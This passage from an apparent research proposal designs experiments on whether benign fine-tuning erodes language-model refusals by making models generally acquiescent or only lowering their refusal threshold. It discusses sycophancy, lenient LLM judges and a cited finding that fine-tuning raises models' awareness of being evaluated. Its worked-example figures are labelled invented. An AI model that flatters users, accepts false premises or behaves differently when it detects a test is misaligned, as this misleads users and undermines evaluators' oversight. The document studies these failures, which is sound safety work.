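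Tasks that call for a "no" contain nothing harmful, so a threshold that applies only to harmful requests should not affect them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes one such test, BrokenMath, which counts a model as sycophantic if it accepts a false premise in a proof. Unanswerable questions are similar, and *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that even leading models struggle to abstain from answering them. But if "no" is always right, a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Asking the model to find the flaw does not help, since an acquiescent model might invent one to comply.

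We can balance these tasks by varying both the text and the request. Half the texts contain an error. Half the requests imply that there is an error ("Find the mistake in this calculation"), and the other half imply that the text is correct ("Explain why this calculation is right").

| Text | Request presumes | Answers by content | Goes along with everything | Criticises everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
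| Flawed | a flaw | reports a flaw | reports a flaw | reports a flaw |
| Flawed | no flaw | reports a flaw | approves | reports a flaw |
| Sound | a flaw | approves | reports a flaw | reports a flaw |
| Sound | no flaw | approves | approves | approves only if it finds nothing to invent |

We score a model by taking how often it reports a flaw when the request presumes there is one and subtracting how often it reports a flaw when the request presumes there is none. A model that answers based on the text's content scores 0, and one that always agrees with the request's presumption scores 1. A model that criticises everything also scores close to 0, but we can distinguish it because it reports flaws in sound texts.

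This is the closest equivalent to a reverse-keyed item, and no study of fine-tuning seems to have used it. Its weakness is that finding errors takes skill. A model that has become worse at arithmetic will rely more on the hint in the request, which looks like acquiescence. A neutral version ("Is this calculation right or wrong?") would show whether the model's arithmetic has changed.

When a user tells a model to decline a request, obeying means refusing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses separate instructions for refusing on safety grounds and for refusing every request. If a fine-tuned model helps with crimes but still declines a trivia question when told to, it can still refuse. If it answers the trivia question anyway, it may have lost the tendency to refuse, as most of the helpful-only models seemed to have done.

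The instruction to decline should come from the user. If it comes from the system prompt and the user asks a question, a model that answers may just be following the user over the system prompt. Even when the user gives the instruction, an acquiescent model and an ordinary one should both decline, so this test can only rule out a broken ability to refuse. The experiment therefore needs all three kinds of request.

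### Training on the same content in different styles

The training data would start with about 2,000 harmless messages, each containing a question, a true remark and a false remark. For example, a user asks how to hard-boil an egg, mentions that eggs contain protein, and adds that water boils at 80°C at sea level. Every answer gives the same cooking instructions, and only one sentence or the layout varies between four groups of models, or arms:

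- *Ordinary answers* add a neutral sentence, such as how long eggs keep in the fridge.
- *Agreeing answers* affirm the true remark: "You're right that eggs contain protein."
- *Correcting answers* correct the false remark: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level, not 80°C."
- *Format-only answers* repeat the ordinary answer word for word as a numbered list.

The extra sentences should be equally long. No answer in the training data endorses a falsehood, so if models in the agreeing arm later accept false statements, they have not simply copied them. The agreeing sentences should also appear in different places and rarely contain the word "yes", or the models might learn only a new opening word. Leaving the false remark uncorrected could teach a model to let mistakes pass, so some models should train on the same questions without the remarks.

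Ibrahim and colleagues' warm and cold answers are the best precedent. In instructions printed in the study's earlier version, they told GPT-4o to rewrite answers without adding bullet points or making them much longer. But for the warm answers, they also told it to validate users' feelings, so warmth and agreement changed together. After training, the warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. Adjusting for length lowered the average rise in errors only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

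The experiment should control length and layout. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that the harmless examples that weakened safety most tended to be long, point-by-point answers. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions in several versions, some asking for lists and others for poems. Harmful compliance rose sharply when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training data. The test should therefore include harmful requests with and without a request for a list. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new answer for each style, so the content changed along with the style. Reformatting the same answers as lists, word for word, would avoid this.

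*How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) tested an even smaller change, varying only whether training answers kept their opening sentences, and found that a single guiding phrase could improve safety.

### How many models to train

With four arms, four model families and five random seeds, researchers would train 80 models. Scores would differ between seeds, and Fraser and colleagues found that scores also varied when they tested the same model repeatedly, more so after fine-tuning.

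The trained model should be the unit of analysis. Asking one model 10,000 questions measures that model precisely, but gives little evidence about what the same training would do with another seed. Likewise, results from five seeds of the same starting model give little evidence about other model families. Researchers should calculate how much each trained model's acquiescence differs from its starting model's, average over the seeds, and check whether the results are consistent across families.

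Training should also be gentle enough to leave scores on general exams almost unchanged, so that lost knowledge does not pass for acquiescence.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the predicted changes after training on ordinary answers. Those for the last hypothesis are based on the assumption that this training makes the Assistant more eager to please.

| Measure | General acquiescence | Threshold shift confined to refusal | Worse recognition of harm | Change of character |
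|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts statements and their opposites | more | same | same | same |
| Agrees with users on both sides | more | same | same | more |
| Goes along with what a task presumes | more | same | same | more, if the user seems to believe it |
| Refuses harmful requests | less | less | less | less |
| Refuses harmless lookalikes | less | less | about the same | less |
| Declines trivia when told to | same or more | same | same | same or more |

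If fine-tuning instils general acquiescence, the first three measures must rise in the same models that come to refuse less. A fall in the last measure would fit none of the hypotheses well and would suggest that the model has lost its tendency to produce refusals.

If models refuse less because they have become more agreeable, the arm trained to correct users should keep more refusals than the arm trained to agree with them. If fine-tuning weakens refusals in some other way, such as by changing the parameters too much, both arms should lose about the same number.

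### A worked example

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** They represent averages over five seeds for one model family. The first three rows are scores where 0 means answering based on content and +1 means always acquiescing.

| Measure | Before | Ordinary | Agreeing | Correcting | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Users' opinions | +0.12 | +0.17 | +0.55 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
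| What tasks presume | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.28 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Harmful requests refused | 92% | 68% | 66% | 70% | 60% |
| Lookalikes refused | 24% | 6% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| d′ | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| c | −0.35 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Trivia declined when told to | 97% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 95% |

After training on ordinary answers, the models refuse far fewer harmful requests and far fewer harmless lookalikes. Discrimination (d′) hardly changes while the refusal threshold (c) rises by 0.89, so the models comply more often but are not much worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

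The score for statements rises by only 0.02. If this change has a standard deviation of 0.03 across the five seeds, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to +0.06. If the researchers decided in advance that a rise below 0.10 was too small to matter, the result is evidence against general acquiescence, not just a failure to detect it.

The change in the score for users' opinions is less clear. The score rises by 0.05, and with a standard deviation of 0.06 the interval runs from −0.02 to +0.12. The models may have become noticeably more sycophantic, so the ordinary arm alone can't rule out a change of character.

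The correcting arm largely settles the question, because its models side with users less than they did before training but still lose almost as many refusals as the others. In the agreeing arm, training makes models more agreeable in all three ways but reduces their refusals by only 2 points more than ordinary training does. Changing the layout reduces refusals by more than those 2 points without making the models more agreeable.

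For this family, the results support a threshold shift confined to refusal. They would have supported general acquiescence if ordinary answers had raised all three scores by, say, 0.20 and the correcting arm had kept most of its refusals.

### Judging the answers

Free-text answers avoid the biases of yes/no formats, but someone has to read tens of thousands of them. Huang had judge models read them and record the decision each one stated, without assessing whether it was right. Two judges disagreed only about whether an answer stated a decision at all.

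Judging refusals requires similarly narrow questions. The judge in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) scores only how directly a model answered, from 0 to 100, whether or not the answer is harmful. A separate question can establish whether the answer would help someone do harm. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, the judge also sets aside incoherent or endlessly repetitive replies, which might otherwise count as compliance.

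Language models are less reliable judges when they have to assess quality, because they tend to approve. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the feedback human experts considered valid, but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

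The "agreeableness bias" that Jain and colleagues describe is not necessarily acquiescence. If we take the judges' rates as exactly 96% of valid feedback accepted and 25% of invalid feedback rejected, d′ is only about 1.1, so they were poor at spotting bad feedback as well as lenient. Reversing the question would help show how much of the leniency was a habit of saying yes. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

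Newer measurements suggest that using better judges reduces such problems but doesn't eliminate them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order of two answers and found that the verdict changed 32% of the time for the smallest judge and between 12% and 15% of the time for the strongest ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including sycophancy, and found that many of these biases badly affected most judges.

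Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9%. Using human labels to estimate each judge's error rates worked better, and reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2.

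*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how such errors distort a rate. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, q₁ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and q₀ the share of harmless replies that it recognises. The share it reports as harmful is:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

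Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of harmful answers and 70% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers rises from 10% to 50%, the reported rate rises from 36% to 60%, so a 40-point increase appears as a 24-point one.

A judge with constant error rates can make a change look smaller but can't create one. However, fine-tuning could alter the error rates, for example if the judge misses more harm in friendly answers. People should therefore label a sample of replies from the original models and from every arm. Ibrahim and colleagues did something similar with 470 replies from models that differed in warmth.

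### Scores with no room to move

A score near zero can mean that a model is unbiased or that the questions were too easy to reveal a bias. Huang found an example of each. GPT-5.4-mini, tested without reasoning, showed almost no overall preference for "yes" or "no" even though it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where a bias could easily have swayed its answers. Gemini 3 Flash also had a low overall score, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the analysis suggested that two large biases were cancelling out.

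The experiment needs statements on which the models are unsure and lookalikes that they sometimes refuse. Researchers should choose these items using runs separate from the "before" test. If they picked lookalikes because a model happened to refuse them in that test, refusals would probably fall in the next test even without training.

In their study of blank images, Zhang and colleagues also used a check that does not depend on signal detection theory and counts only the requests whose outcome changed. If *a* requests went from answered to refused and *b* went from refused to answered, the measure is log[(a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)]. With 4 new refusals and 60 new answers, it is −2.6, a clear move towards compliance. Calculating it separately for harmful requests and lookalikes shows whether both moved.

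Fine-tuning may also change whether a model notices that it is being tested. Baek and colleagues found that sycophantic training made three of their four models significantly more aware of evaluations and had a weaker effect on the fourth. Some prompts should therefore look like ordinary use, or a change in test awareness could be mistaken for a change in how often the model agrees.

### Does one style factor fit all three sets?

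If a single tendency underlies all three kinds of agreement, the models that become most likely to accept statements should also become most likely to agree with users and comply with requests. Factor analysis can test this, but it needs more than three scores per model, because one factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

Researchers can split each set at random into two halves, which gives six scores, and then compare a one-factor analysis with one that has a separate factor for each set. If there is one tendency, the change on half of the statements should predict the change on requests about as well as it predicts the change on the other half of the statements, after allowing for how reliable each score is.

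This analysis should compare models within the same arm and family, because agreeing answers could strengthen two unrelated tendencies at once and so create a correlation across arms. It should also account for exam scores, since a badly damaged model may do worse on everything. With 80 models in 16 groups, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.25 in either direction, so the test could detect a strong common factor but not rule out a weak one.

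### What statistical correction can do

Corrections such as Bhatt and Ivanova's can show what a model's answers would look like without a response style, but they don't change the answers users get. The invented model trained on ordinary answers still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as before, but fails to refuse 32% of the harmful ones. A developer can tell from its d′ that moving the threshold back might be enough, but still has to move it by retraining the model or changing its instructions.

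A developer could apply a yes/no correction to a deployed model, for instance when it only has to approve or reject a document. But Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections rarely worked on a different set of questions, and a written answer to a harmful request has no single number to adjust.
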